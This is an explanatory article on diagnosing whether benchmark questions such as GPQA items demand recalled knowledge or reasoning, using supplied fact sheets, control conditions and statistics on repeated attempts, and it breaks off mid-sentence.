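# Diagnosing whether benchmark questions demand knowledge or reasoning by supplying the background facts

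## What it means for a question to demand knowledge or reasoning

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The result is usually a single number, the share of questions the model gets right, which doesn't show why the model missed the rest. Models and people can miss a hard question because they lack a fact, or because they have all the facts but cannot work out the answer from them.

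Two invented questions show the difference.

> Which vitamin contains an atom of cobalt?

> A recessive disease is visible from birth. A healthy woman and a healthy man each have a brother with the disease, but all four of their parents are healthy. The couple's first child is healthy. What is the chance that their second child will have the disease?

The answer to the vitamin question is B12. Answering it requires only recalling that fact, and thinking harder will not help a reader who does not know it.

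The inheritance question is still hard when the genetics is supplied. Solving it takes only two genetic rules. A recessive disease appears only in people with two faulty copies of a gene, and each parent passes on one of their two copies at random. Healthy parents of a sick child must therefore each carry one faulty copy. Their children can inherit four equally likely combinations. Good health rules out one of these, and two of the remaining three include a faulty copy, so the woman and the man each have a 2/3 probability of being a carrier. The probability that both are carriers is 4/9, but their healthy first child lowers it to (4/9 × 3/4) ÷ 8/9 = 3/8. Two carriers have a sick child one time in four, so the answer is 3/32. Many people who know both rules will answer 1/9 because they forget to account for the first child's health.

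An *item* is one benchmark question, with its answer and any answer options. A *solver* is the person or AI model that attempts it. *Background facts* are general statements (definitions, laws, constants, mechanisms) that the solution uses but the question does not state, like the two rules of inheritance. An item is *recall-bound* for a solver who fails it without the key facts but solves it when given them. It is *reasoning-bound* for a solver who still fails when given all the key facts. Neither label applies if the solver answers correctly without help, since there is no failure to explain.

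Whether an item is recall-bound or reasoning-bound depends on who is solving it. A genetic counsellor has so often seen that a patient's healthy brother or sister is a carrier with probability 2/3 that she remembers it, and she may well solve the inheritance question without help. For a statistician who fails because he has forgotten what "recessive" means, the item is recall-bound. For a school pupil who has both rules on a card and answers 1/9, the same item is reasoning-bound, because the pupil must derive what the counsellor remembers. The line between a fact and an inference also depends on the solver. If the pupil's card also gave the 2/3 probability, the pupil could read a good part of what otherwise has to be worked out.

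Whether a question demands knowledge or reasoning from an AI model depends on the model's training data. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) distinguish memorization, the near-exact reproduction of text a model has seen, from comprehension, which consists of learned associations that survive a change of wording. They define reasoning as a search through intermediate concepts, with the length of the search depending on the problem. One of their examples of recall is a question from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Someone who has never met the term cannot derive it from the question. They also describe how training can shift a question from reasoning towards recall. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason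 through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can complete the next one as a familiar pattern. If the test question itself was in the training data, the model may need only memory. A label of "knowledge" or "reasoning" that was right for a 2023 model can therefore be wrong for a 2026 model, even if the question is unchanged.

Benchmark makers still often label questions as knowledge or reasoning without specifying a solver. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that ranks AI models, adopted HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question revision of the expert-written benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Half its questions are classed as reasoning and half as knowledge. Such a label is best read as describing what the question demands of a typical solver.

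### GPQA and who can solve it

GPQA, the Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A benchmark, is a good case for trying out these definitions because its builders measured how people with and without the relevant training scored on it. David Rein, Betty Li Hou and colleagues released it in November 2023, according to *GPQA*, an entry in the catalogue of scientific benchmarks kept by the industry consortium MLCommons. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 multiple-choice questions, each with four options. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the first results. Experts who held or were pursuing a doctorate in the question's field scored 65%. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, though they spent over half an hour per question on average and had free use of the web. The best baseline with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored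 39%.

Random guessing among four options yields 25% on average, so these scores overstate how many questions people solved. If we crudely assume that a person either knows the answer or guesses at random, a score of 34% means solving about 12% of the questions, and the experts' 65% means solving about 53%.

Most published scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Its selection rule keeps questions that both expert validators answered correctly and most of the non-experts got wrong. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) counts 93 chemistry questions, 86 physics questions and 19 biology questions in the subset, and gives expert accuracy as 81.3%. Under a strict reading of the rule, the validating experts would have scored 100%, so either the builders applied it more loosely or the figure describes other experts.

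GPQA's builders ask users not to publish its questions, because questions posted online can end up in a later model's training data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) goes further and avoids even paraphrasing them.

Leading models now score in the mid-90s on Diamond. The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, gives Astra 96.0%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 93.7%. These are a developer's own figures, but independent tests give similar scores. On 1 September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models, had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20%. The research organisation Epoch AI compared developers' claims for models from 2023 to 2025 with its own measurements and found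 small gaps. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the claimed score was 86.4% and the measured score was 84.8%, a difference within the measurement's standard error. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists it among legacy evaluations.

A model that scores 96% is hard to use for diagnosis. It misses about eight of the 198 questions, and some of those may have faulty answer keys. The other 190 can't be used to tell whether knowledge or reasoning is the obstacle, because the model already answers them correctly. Most GPQA items can therefore be diagnosed only with weaker solvers. The Vals AI leaderboard lists 138 models to choose from, including Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 50.00%, leaving about 99 failures to explain, and GPT-4o Mini, which scored 44.19%. A much weaker model would be a poor choice. GPT-3.5, at 30.56%, is so close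 to chance that many of its correct answers must be lucky guesses. Any diagnosis made with Llama applies to Llama and may not carry over to other models.

### The dispute over what GPQA measures

People who report GPQA scores disagree about whether the scores measure knowledge or reasoning. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, a page in the UK government's open collection of AI tests, calls the benchmark a "STEM Knowledge Challenge", while MLCommons files the same questions under "Reasoning & Generalization".

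The bluntest case for specialised knowledge is an essay on the website From the New World, which objects to Anthropic's presentation of GPQA as a reasoning benchmark. GPQA's builders made its questions "Google-proof" by checking that clever, well-motivated doctoral candidates from other fields could not solve them. The essay argues that if general intelligence plus a search engine is not enough, the test rewards very narrow expertise, and high scores would not be evidence that language models reason better than people.

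Those who treat GPQA as a reasoning test draw the opposite conclusion from the same design. Vals AI describes the questions as requiring deep understanding and reasoning rather than recalled or searched-for facts. The non-experts could look up any fact available on the web, so if they still failed, they presumably lacked something other than facts. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses GPQA as its representative example of the classic reasoning benchmark, now saturated.

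The gap between the experts' 65% and the generalists' 34% does not show whether the test demands knowledge or reasoning, because experts differ from generalists in both. The generalists had the web but may still have lacked the right facts. A searcher has to know which fact to search for, and a physicist faced with a question about organic synthesis may not know what the relevant mechanism is called. But experts also have more practice at reasoning in their field, since a chemist's training includes years of practice at a particular sort of inference.

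Some of the material in the essay counts against its thesis. It quotes the GPQA paper's remark that many expert errors were mistakes caused by the difficulty of the questions, in cases where the experts did not dispute the right answer. A conservative allowance for such mistakes raises expert agreement to 74%. Some of these may have been lapses of memory, but when people who know their field get a question in it wrong, faulty reasoning is at least a possible cause. In a comment on the same page, someone with a doctorate in organic chemistry says that most chemists with that degree would not reach the answer to one chemistry question without writing out all the cases, and perhaps not even then.

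Evidence from models is also mixed. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that GPQA questions often combine domain knowledge with logical reasoning, but that chain-of-thought prompting, which tells the model to write out its steps before answering, does not consistently raise scores. If multi-step inference were the main difficulty, one would expect consistent gains. Models with a built-in thinking mode do score higher when they use it. On the Vals AI leaderboard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 67.42% to 75.25% with thinking switched on, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 79.55% to 85.86%. These gains may not come from reasoning alone, since the KRUX experiments in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggest that writing out thoughts also helps a model recall facts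 it already holds.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from treating GPQA as one thing. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* breaks Diamond results down by subject and finds that reasoning models benefit a great deal from step-by-step solutions in physics but still lag in chemistry and biology. The reason may be that many physics questions need several simple mathematical steps, whereas the other subjects depend more on knowledge or on steps specific to the field, such as breaking down a reaction. (With 19 biology questions, a single answer moves the biology score by more than five points, so that part of the comparison is weak.) The same models write the most on chemistry questions, so a long answer doesn't show that extra reasoning is helping. Individual questions probably differ too. Li and colleagues selected the parts of GPQA and nine other science benchmarks that seemed to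 demand both knowledge and multi-step reasoning, and still found questions that take little deduction once the solver remembers the relevant fact. On this evidence, it makes sense to diagnose each question separately.

### Why the distinction matters for oversight

GPQA's builders wanted it to be used for scalable oversight research as well as for ranking models. In *GPQA is difficult enough to be useful for scalable oversight research*, Belshaw reports their claim that the questions are hard enough for such research on models much more capable than those of the time. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor could not have done and might not be able to check. Researchers can study it by choosing tasks on which a model does better than an ordinary person but worse than an expert. Non-experts try to get correct answers with the model's help, and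 researchers compare their answers with the experts'. This explains GPQA's unusual requirement that specialists can answer a question but intelligent non-experts with a web browser cannot.

Suppose such an outsider has to judge a model's answer to a chemistry question. If the question is recall-bound for her, she can check the answer herself once she has a reference sheet of the reaction rules. If it is reasoning-bound, the sheet doesn't help. She needs support with the inference, perhaps a solution cut into steps small enough to verify one at a time, or a second model that looks for flaws in the first one's argument. A research team that misreads the difficulty will build the wrong aid. It might see supervisors improve on recall-bound items and conclude that its method works, when the method only supplied facts.

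The solver who matters here is the human supervisor. A model now scores 96% on Diamond, but the questions are still as hard for the outsider, who scores 34%, as they were in 2023. Labels found with a weak model may not apply to the supervisor, since she and the model may lack different facts.

Three techniques can sort items by what they demand. The *supplied-facts test* compares a solver's accuracy on an item without the background facts (*closed-book accuracy*) and with them. The error rate that remains when the facts are supplied is the item's *residual difficulty*. In annotation, people or models read each item and its solution and record the knowledge and the kinds of step that the solution requires. Step counting measures the number of inferences in a reference solution (the item's *step count*) and tests whether solvers fail more often on items with higher counts.

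## Choosing and writing the facts to supply

The supplied-facts test depends on the background facts the solver receives. If a fact needed for the solution is missing, the solver may fail because it lacks that knowledge, and the item will wrongly count as reasoning-bound. The opposite fault is *leakage*, where the supplied facts reveal the answer or how to reach it. Leakage helps with reasoning as well as knowledge, so it makes a reasoning-bound item look recall-bound.

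### From a worked solution to a sheet of facts

A standard exercise from introductory chemistry will serve as the example.

> What is the pH of a 0.10 M solution of a weak acid with Ka = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵?

The answer is 2.87. pH measures acidity, 0.10 M means the acid's concentration is 0.10 moles per litre, and Ka measures how readily the acid splits into a hydrogen ion and a negative ion. Writing the sheet takes five steps.

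1. Write a reference solution with one inference per line.
2. Mark every statement it uses that neither the question nor an earlier line provides.
3. Rewrite each marked statement as a general sentence that makes sense on its own. "The two ion concentrations are equal here" is a conclusion about this item. "Each acid molecule that splits yields one hydrogen ion and one negative ion" is a background fact.
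4. Check that the sheet is complete. Every line of the solution should follow from the question, the sheet and the earlier lines.
5. Remove anything that names the answer, echoes the wording of an answer option or uses the question's own numbers.

The first stage, choosing and writing the facts, is the slow one. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) describes EntailmentBank, a set of 1,840 school science questions for which trained annotators wrote out the whole chain of inference from facts to answer. Each step had to contain a single inference, and the annotators aimed to include all the knowledge a young child would need. They worked from a pool of likely facts, adding their own where it fell short, and a second annotator reviewed each step. This took about 20 minutes per question, and graduate-level questions would presumably take longer.

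A model can write reference solutions more cheaply. *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean benchmarks, gave GPT-5.4 each question with its options and correct answer, and had it explain how to reach that answer. The researchers then checked 150 of these explanations by giving them to a model, which recovered the correct answer every time, compared with 118 times from the question and options alone. This is limited evidence that the explanations are sound. GPT-5.4 already knew the answers when it wrote them, so it could hardly avoid pointing to those answers, and the model reading them could already answer all but 32 of the questions. The check shows that the explanations lead to the right answer, but it could easily overlook a false or omitted fact in them.

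The third step can borrow a rule from Li and colleagues, who require each question that probes whether a model holds a fact to be fully understandable on its own, without phrases like "this approach" that assume earlier context. The rule also suits background facts, because a sentence that makes sense only beside the item often gives away part of the solution. Similarly, *CHAMP* (Mao, Kim and Zhou, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of annotation for school competition problems: concepts, which are general mathematical facts, and hints, which are tricks specific to one problem. "Assume that hardly any of the acid splits" is a hint, so it doesn't belong on the sheet.

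Collecting all the facts a question needs is hard. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) presents StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions for which paid workers collected supporting paragraphs from Wikipedia. Experts judged the paragraphs chosen by a single worker sufficient for only 79 of 100 questions. In a separate check, workers tried to answer every sub-question using only the collected paragraphs, and reached the correct answer in 82 of 100 cases. With another worker's paragraphs, the total rose to 88. At least two people should therefore gather facts for each item.

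The solver under test cannot check whether the sheet is complete. If it fails when given the sheet, the cause could be a missing fact or a failure of reasoning, and the test is meant to determine which. A person can tell by going through the solution line by line.

A fact sheet that is complete for one solution may be incomplete for another. Geva and colleagues had two workers break down the same 50 questions into steps, and the workers followed the same line of reasoning on 44. On the other six, a sheet written for one worker's solution might lack facts that the other's requires. If a second solution is known, the sheet should include its facts too.

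For the last step, *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (Su, Long and colleagues, 2026) is a good model. Its benchmark, SRA-Bench, comes with 636 instruction sheets on theorems, medical calculators, programming libraries and similar topics. A language model drafted each sheet, and experts revised it, replacing any worked example that overlapped with a test question and removing constants specific to the benchmark. They also left what the paper calls an application gap, meaning that even with the right sheet, the solver still has to interpret the question, identify which case applies, pick out the values and carry out the procedure.

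### How finely to cut the facts

A sheet can pass all five steps and still contain most of the reasoning. Consider two sheets for the weak-acid item. The first has only definitions:

- For an acid HA that splits into H⁺ and A⁻, Ka = [H⁺][A⁻] / [HA], where the brackets stand for concentrations once the reaction has settled.
- pH = −log₁₀[H⁺].

The second sheet has the finished formula, where C is the acid's initial concentration:

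- For a weak acid, pH = −log₁₀ √(Ka × C).

Given the definitions, the solver has to see that the acid splits into equal amounts of the two ions. If that amount is x, then 0.10 − x of the acid remains, and Ka = x² / (0.10 − x). The solver must then notice that x is tiny compared with 0.10, so x² is approximately 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.10. This makes x about 1.34 × 10⁻³ and the pH 2.87. Given the formula, the solver only has to substitute two numbers.

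Suppose a student fails the question without help. She fails again with the definitions, because she doesn't realise that the two ion concentrations are equal, but she succeeds with the formula. The item is reasoning-bound for her when she is given the definitions and recall-bound when she is given the formula. The formula is general and contains none of the question's numbers, but it gives her the result of a derivation she would otherwise have to do herself.

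(The derivation includes an approximation. A solver who works out the quadratic exactly gets 2.88, so the answer key should accept both values. Otherwise the most careful solvers will count as failures of reasoning.)

Neither sheet is the single correct one, since a practising chemist remembers the formula, much as the genetic counsellor remembers the 2/3 probability. The tester needs to choose the level of detail before testing and keep to it for every item. A workable rule is to remove any fact that follows from the others on the sheet, and to stop at statements that the solver's textbook asserts without deriving. This rule keeps the definitions and removes the formula.

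Testing with both sheets is better still, if there is time. A solver who fails with the definitions but succeeds with the formula has trouble with the derivation. One who fails even with the formula may be making arithmetic mistakes or may not understand what the symbols stand for.

Results on one benchmark suggest that the level of detail can matter a great deal. In *TheoremQA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023) collected 800 university-level questions, each of which depends on a particular theorem. They had GPT-4 write a paragraph describing each theorem, corrected it, and added it to the prompt. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point, from 30.2% to 30.8% for ChatGPT, from 24.9% to 25.4% for Claude-v1, and from 13.5% to 14.2% for Alpaca, a small open model.

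Su and colleagues later tested six models on 747 of the same questions with their own instruction sheets, and all six improved. The smallest gain was 4.3 percentage points, for Qwen3-235B, and the largest was 19.0, for Qwen3-4B, which rose from 50.7% to 69.7%. Their sheets explain when a theorem applies, how to use it and which mistakes to avoid, so they are closer to the finished formula than to the definitions. But the models are also at least a year newer, and may be better at using information in their prompts. Testing the same models with both kinds of sheet would separate the two explanations.

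The tiny gains in 2023 may have another explanation. According to *BRIGHT* (2024), a benchmark for search systems, TheoremQA questions often name the required theorem. A model trained on the theorem may recall it from the name alone, in which case supplying the text would add little.

Alpaca's result is harder to explain in this way. When Chen and colleagues sorted a sample of wrong answers by cause, they attributed most of Alpaca's errors to not knowing the theorem at all. Yet supplying the theorem raised its score by only 0.7 points. Alpaca probably lacked both the knowledge and the ability to use it, and reading its wrong answers revealed only the first problem. (Random guessing scores 10.5% on this benchmark, so Alpaca could do very little of it in any case.)

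### Where the facts come from

The person who wrote a question seems the natural one to ask for its facts. Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018) tried this early on with the OpenBookQA benchmark, in *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?* Each crowd worker received a core science fact, such as that metals conduct electricity, and thought of an everyday fact to combine with it, such as that suits of armour are made of metal. The worker then wrote a four-option question that was supposed to require both facts.

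Mihaylov and colleagues trained small neural networks on these questions. Networks given no facts scored about 50% on the test set, those given the core fact scored 55.8%, and those given both facts scored 76.9%. People scored about 92%.

They also looked at individual questions in the development set, a separate group of 500. The network given both facts answered 405 correctly. All four networks without facts failed on 69 of those 405, so these 69 are the best candidates for recall-bound items. The network with both facts and every model without them failed on another 42 questions.

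Not all 42 questions are reasoning-bound. Mihaylov and colleagues point out that the core fact sometimes didn't help with the question, and that the second fact was often incomplete or only distantly related. One of their examples asks which option is not a layer of the Earth. The question writer's second fact was that the last layer is the outer core. This is false, since the inner core lies inside it. The network chose "inner core" with 92% confidence, which is wrong according to the answer key but consistent with the fact it was given. A different example looks more like a real failure of reasoning. It asks what rain on a hillside farm could do to the land below, and the supplied facts were that runoff carries fertilizer and that fertilizer can poison other crops. The right answer was "all of these", but the network put 95% of its confidence on a single option.

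The 405 successes are equally suspect. In one published example, the question is what frilled sharks and angler fish are known as, and the correct option is "Deep sea animals". The second fact on the sheet lists both fish as examples of deep sea animals, so a solver hardly needs to reason or even know any biology.

An independent expert can avoid some of these problems because they have no stake in how the question was meant to work. *SciPredict* (2026) includes expert-written background for questions about the outcomes of scientific experiments. It also tested background that the models wrote for themselves, which usually lowered accuracy and rarely helped when added to the experts' version. The solver's own notes are therefore a poor substitute for an expert's. Experts may leave out facts that seem obvious to them, which is a good reason to borrow EntailmentBank's rule about the young child.

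Textbook passages are useful because nobody wrote them with the item's answer in mind. ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, already separates the two things the procedure needs: a lecture with general background and a step-by-step solution. *Thinking in a Crowd* (2025) uses 6,828 of its questions to study how extra information affects models, with the lectures serving as helpful context and as the basis for misleading versions. But a passage may omit facts the item needs and include a lot of irrelevant material.

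A theorem is easy to check against a reference work, but a solution often uses more than one fact. The easiest way to collect the facts is probably to extract them from a stronger model's reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards its answer), as Li and colleagues did. The trace also reflects that model's plan for solving the problem, so facts taken from it need careful checks for leakage.

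Wherever the facts come from, two competent people will not produce the same sheet. In StrategyQA, different workers looked for evidence for the same step. Geva and colleagues measured the overlap by dividing the number of paragraphs both workers had chosen by the number either had chosen. It averaged 0.43 for paragraphs and 0.69 for whole Wikipedia pages. Much of this disagreement is harmless, because the same information was often available in several places. Still, it is worth writing a second, independent sheet for a sample of items to see whether any labels change.

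### Why choosing the facts is already reasoning

The main objection to the supplied-facts test is that choosing the relevant facts is part of solving an item, and whoever writes the sheet has already done it. This applies even if the sheet is complete and gives no hint of the answer. A pupil given two genetics rules on a card doesn't have to work out which rules bear on the couple's second child, as a pupil with a whole textbook would. If the objection is right, even a perfect sheet removes some of the reasoning it was supposed to leave in place, and the test will count too many items as recall-bound.

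Supplied facts can reveal the reasoning that a question is meant to test. To answer StrategyQA's title question, "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", one has to think of comparing the dates of Aristotle's life with the date of the laptop's invention. Supplying a paragraph about each more or less reveals that idea.

Geva and colleagues' results are compatible with this but don't prove it. Their model, a version of the language model RoBERTa, scored 63.6% without context and 70.7% with the paragraphs that workers had selected. Always giving the more common answer would score 53.9%. Adding the sequence of steps raised the model's accuracy only to 72.0%, a gain not much larger than the variation between training runs. Perhaps the steps added so little because the paragraphs had already revealed them. Or perhaps the model was too weak to use them, since it still got 28% of the questions wrong with both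 the paragraphs and the steps.

I find no such ambiguity about the direction of SciPredict's result. 

*SciPredict* removed from each sheet the facts that a model had already shown it knew, and nearly all models were less accurate than with the full sheet. A sheet therefore does more than supply missing facts. Restating a known fact may show the model which of the things it knows are relevant, as the objection claims, or it may help the model recall a fact it would otherwise have missed.

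EntailmentBank gives a rough idea of how much performance can drop when a model must select the relevant facts itself. Dalvi and colleagues trained a model to build the chain of inference for a question when it already had the correct answer. With only the needed facts, 35.3% of its chains matched the annotators' perfectly. This fell to 25.6% when distractors brought the total to 30 sentences, and to 2.9% when the model had to rely on a search of the full collection of facts. The last drop is not purely due to selection, because the search found only 66.1% of the needed facts on average. The scoring was also strict, since human judges accepted 58% of a sample of 50 chains built from the needed facts alone. Because the model had the answer from the start, these figures measure how well it could construct an argument, which is not quite the same as answering a question.

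### Control conditions

The objection is sound, but how much it matters can vary from item to item. Adding a few conditions that each change only what the solver receives makes it possible to measure this.

| What the solver receives | How to read the result |
|---|---|
| Facts from the same field that the item does not need | If these help as much as the real sheet, the gain comes from a reminder of the topic or from the longer prompt. If they don't help, the content of the real sheet matters. |
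| The needed facts mixed with distractors | If accuracy holds up, the solver can find the relevant facts itself. If it falls back towards closed-book accuracy, the clean sheet was probably doing the selecting. |
| A whole chapter | Success is strong evidence for a recall-bound item, since nobody selected the facts for the solver. Failure may reflect poor selection, or difficulty with a long text. |
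| The sheet with one fact left out, for each fact in turn | A drop shows which fact the solver was relying on. If one fact accounts for the whole gain, it should be checked for leakage. |
| The facts and answer options, without the question | If the solver does better than with the options alone, the facts point to the answer. |

Distractors should be facts that a solver could mistake for relevant ones. For the weak-acid item, they might cover buffer solutions or the solubility of salts. Su and colleagues chose theirs by running two search methods on each question and taking the highest-ranked sheets that were not needed. They put two, four or eight of these in the prompt with the right sheet, in random order. Accuracy fell as the number of distractors grew, and larger models were not consistently better at ignoring them.

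Some of that fall may come from the amount of text. In another version of the experiment, the models saw only the name and a short description of each sheet and opened the ones they wanted. Accuracy was more stable, even though the models still had to choose among the same sheets. So it helps to keep distractors short and to run a comparison with the same number of facts from an unrelated field. Those facts lengthen the prompt equally but are easy to dismiss, so any further loss with the plausible distractors is more likely to come from the difficulty of picking out the relevant facts.

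If a question names the theorem it needs, the solver is told which fact to use even in the closed-book condition, so adding distractors will reveal little about its ability to select the relevant fact. *BRIGHT* rewrote TheoremQA questions as practical scenarios to make the reasoning steps less explicit, and kept 206 that remained solvable and consistent with the originals. These would be a better starting point for testing selection.

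When the solver sees the facts and options but not the question, the baseline for its score should be the score from the options alone. In OpenBookQA, a network that saw only the four options scored 49.6%, when chance would be 25%, because it had learned which kinds of option tend to be correct. Researchers who compared the facts-and-options score with chance would wrongly attribute the effect of clues in the options to the fact sheet. The deep-sea item would very likely fail this control, but the pH formula would pass because it doesn't point to any option without the question's numbers. This control can detect a sheet that leaks the answer, but detecting one that leaks the derivation still requires comparing a coarse sheet with a fine one.

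Leaving out one fact at a time is the control that requires the most runs, since a sheet with six facts needs six more conditions, each with enough repeated attempts to distinguish a real drop from chance. It can also miss overlapping facts, because removing either one may make no difference even though the solver needs one of the two. It is best kept for items whose labels matter most.

Suppose a model fails the weak-acid item unaided, solves it when given the two definitions, and fails again when the definitions are mixed with ten other facts about solutions. The item counts as recall-bound for this model, but giving the model a chemistry textbook would probably not help. Evaluators should record the result with distractors beside the label, so that anyone choosing an aid for the model knows the aid must also help it find the right facts.

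## Running the comparison and measuring the difficulty that remains

In the supplied-facts test, the same solver attempts the same item many times, half with the fact sheet and half without. Everything else must stay the same, including the instructions, the time allowed and the marking. A model should start each attempt in a fresh conversation so that it can't see its earlier answers. If the item has answer options, the tester should shuffle them for every attempt. Otherwise a solver that always picks option B would score 100% on some items and 0% on others without knowing anything.

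Repetition matters because a language model samples its words partly at random, so it can solve an item on one attempt and fail it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the sampling is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against setting it to zero to make the results look steadier. In one of his examples, a model answering true/false questions at temperature zero always gets right the questions it used to get right more than half the time, and always gets the rest wrong. A model that normally solves an item in 35% of attempts without the facts and 45% with them would then score zero in both conditions, and the tester would miss the improvement.

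### Calculating what the facts removed

Let p₀ be the closed-book accuracy and p₁ the accuracy with the facts. Two other quantities follow from them:

- Residual difficulty = 1 − p₁
- Share of failures removed = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

Physics teachers have long measured how much a class learns from a course with the formula for the share of failures removed. Hake calls it the normalized gain in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*. A class that rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalized gain is 0.34. In the supplied-facts test, the fact sheet takes the place of the course.

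On multiple-choice items, such as those in GPQA, lucky guesses inflate both accuracies. The usual correction replaces an accuracy p with (p − c) / (1 − c), where c is the chance that a blind guess succeeds.

Suppose a model attempts a four-option question about enzymes 40 times in each condition. It answers correctly 14 times without the facts and 34 times with them.

| | Uncorrected | Corrected for guessing |
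|---|---|---|
| Closed-book accuracy | 14/40 = 0.35 | 0.10/0.75 = 0.13 |
| Accuracy with facts | 34/40 = 0.85 | 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 |
| Residual difficulty | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Share of failures removed | 0.50/0.65 = 0.77 | 0.67/0.87 = 0.77 |

For any item, the correction raises the residual difficulty but leaves the share removed unchanged. The correction divides every error rate by 1 − c, and this factor cancels in the share removed, 1 − (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀), which depends only on the ratio of the two error rates.

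The correction is accurate only if the solver either knows the answer or guesses blindly. If the facts let a solver rule out two of the four options but not choose between the other two, its accuracy rises from 25% to 50% and the share of failures removed is 0.33, although it never works out the answer. The correction doesn't fix this, because it uses the same value of c in both conditions even though the solver's real chance of guessing correctly has doubled. Where the question allows it, the tester can avoid the problem by removing the options and asking for the answer directly. *Formula Scoring of Multiple choice Tests* (2025) reports that corrected scores do not approximate scores from comparable fill-in-the-blank tests, so correcting multiple-choice scores is not a substitute.

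The share of failures removed is also unreliable when closed-book accuracy is already high. A solver that goes from 38 to 39 correct answers out of 40 halves its failures by changing only one answer.

### How many attempts are enough

Now suppose the same model attempts a four-option question about orbits, and goes from 14 correct answers out of 40 without the facts to 18 with them. The difference in accuracy is 0.10. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance if the tester repeated the experiment, is

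√[(0.35 × 0.65)/40 + (0.45 × 0.55)/40] ≈ 0.11

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 31, so these results don't establish whether the facts helped. For the enzyme item, the difference is 0.50 and the standard error is 0.09, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The number of attempts needed in each condition to settle the matter is roughly

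n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For the orbit item, n is 7.84 × 0.475 / 0.01, or about 373 attempts per condition, more than nine times as many as in the original test. The software library *evalci* (2026) uses the same kind of approximation to calculate how many questions are needed to compare two models.

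Running that many attempts may not be worthwhile. Even if the 10-point gain is real, the residual difficulty is 0.55, or 0.73 after correcting for guessing, so missing facts are a small part of what makes the item hard. A tester who only cares about gains of 20 points or more needs about 93 attempts per condition. It's best to choose this threshold before testing, because the observed difference may be mostly luck.

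Estimating the average effect of facts over a whole benchmark takes far fewer attempts per item. In Miller's worked example, where the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, answering each question twice instead of once reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and answering four times halves it. Repeats can never reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from which questions are in the set. Miller also warns against pooling repeated answers as if they were independent, so forty attempts at each of 100 items should not be counted as 4,000 separate pieces of evidence about the benchmark.

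The tester should calculate the difference between conditions for each item, then average these differences. Some items are hard in both conditions and others are easy in both, and pairing the results by item stops that variation from obscuring the effect of the facts. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), this pairing, combined with averaging over repeated answers, can let testers detect differences several times smaller than they otherwise could.

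### Four outcomes and what else could explain them

Sorting items into outcomes requires a rule for when an item counts as solved if the solver only sometimes answers it correctly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of how models recall facts, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) required more than half of a model's answers to a question to be correct. On a four-option item, a score above half after correcting for guessing corresponds to more than 62.5% correct before the correction, or at least 26 correct answers out of 40. By this rule, the model solved the enzyme item only when given the facts, and it failed the orbit item in both conditions.

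Success in both conditions suggests that a solver already has the knowledge and can do the reasoning, but it may instead have memorized the item, picked up on clues in the answer options, or found a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model might answer "the United States" without working out the year, because her name and the country often appear together in its training data. To prevent this, they excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

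If the solver answers correctly once it has the facts, the main alternative to labelling the question "recall-bound" is that the facts leaked the answer. The control conditions described earlier are designed to detect such leakage. A sensible written explanation from the solver doesn't rule it out. Hawkins, Frank and colleagues (2011) found in *Probing Student Understanding With Alternative Questioning Strategies* that physics students who were given the correct answer to a question about electric circuits could offer valuable reasoning for it, even though they did not pick that answer by themselves.

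Luck can produce apparent rescues too. Suppose a tester tries each item three times without facts and keeps those the model always fails. A model with a 50% chance of solving an item will fail it three times in a row one time in eight. When the tester supplies the facts, accuracy on such items will appear to rise from 0% to 50% even if the facts don't help. The tester should therefore measure closed-book accuracy again after selecting the items, and discard the attempts used for selection.

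Failure in both conditions suggests that the item is reasoning-bound. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) supports the idea that having the right information is often not enough. On questions that required combining several pieces of evidence, all the models tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, produced some chains of reasoning that were only partly correct, even when they had the right number of steps. But failure in both conditions can also have more mundane causes:

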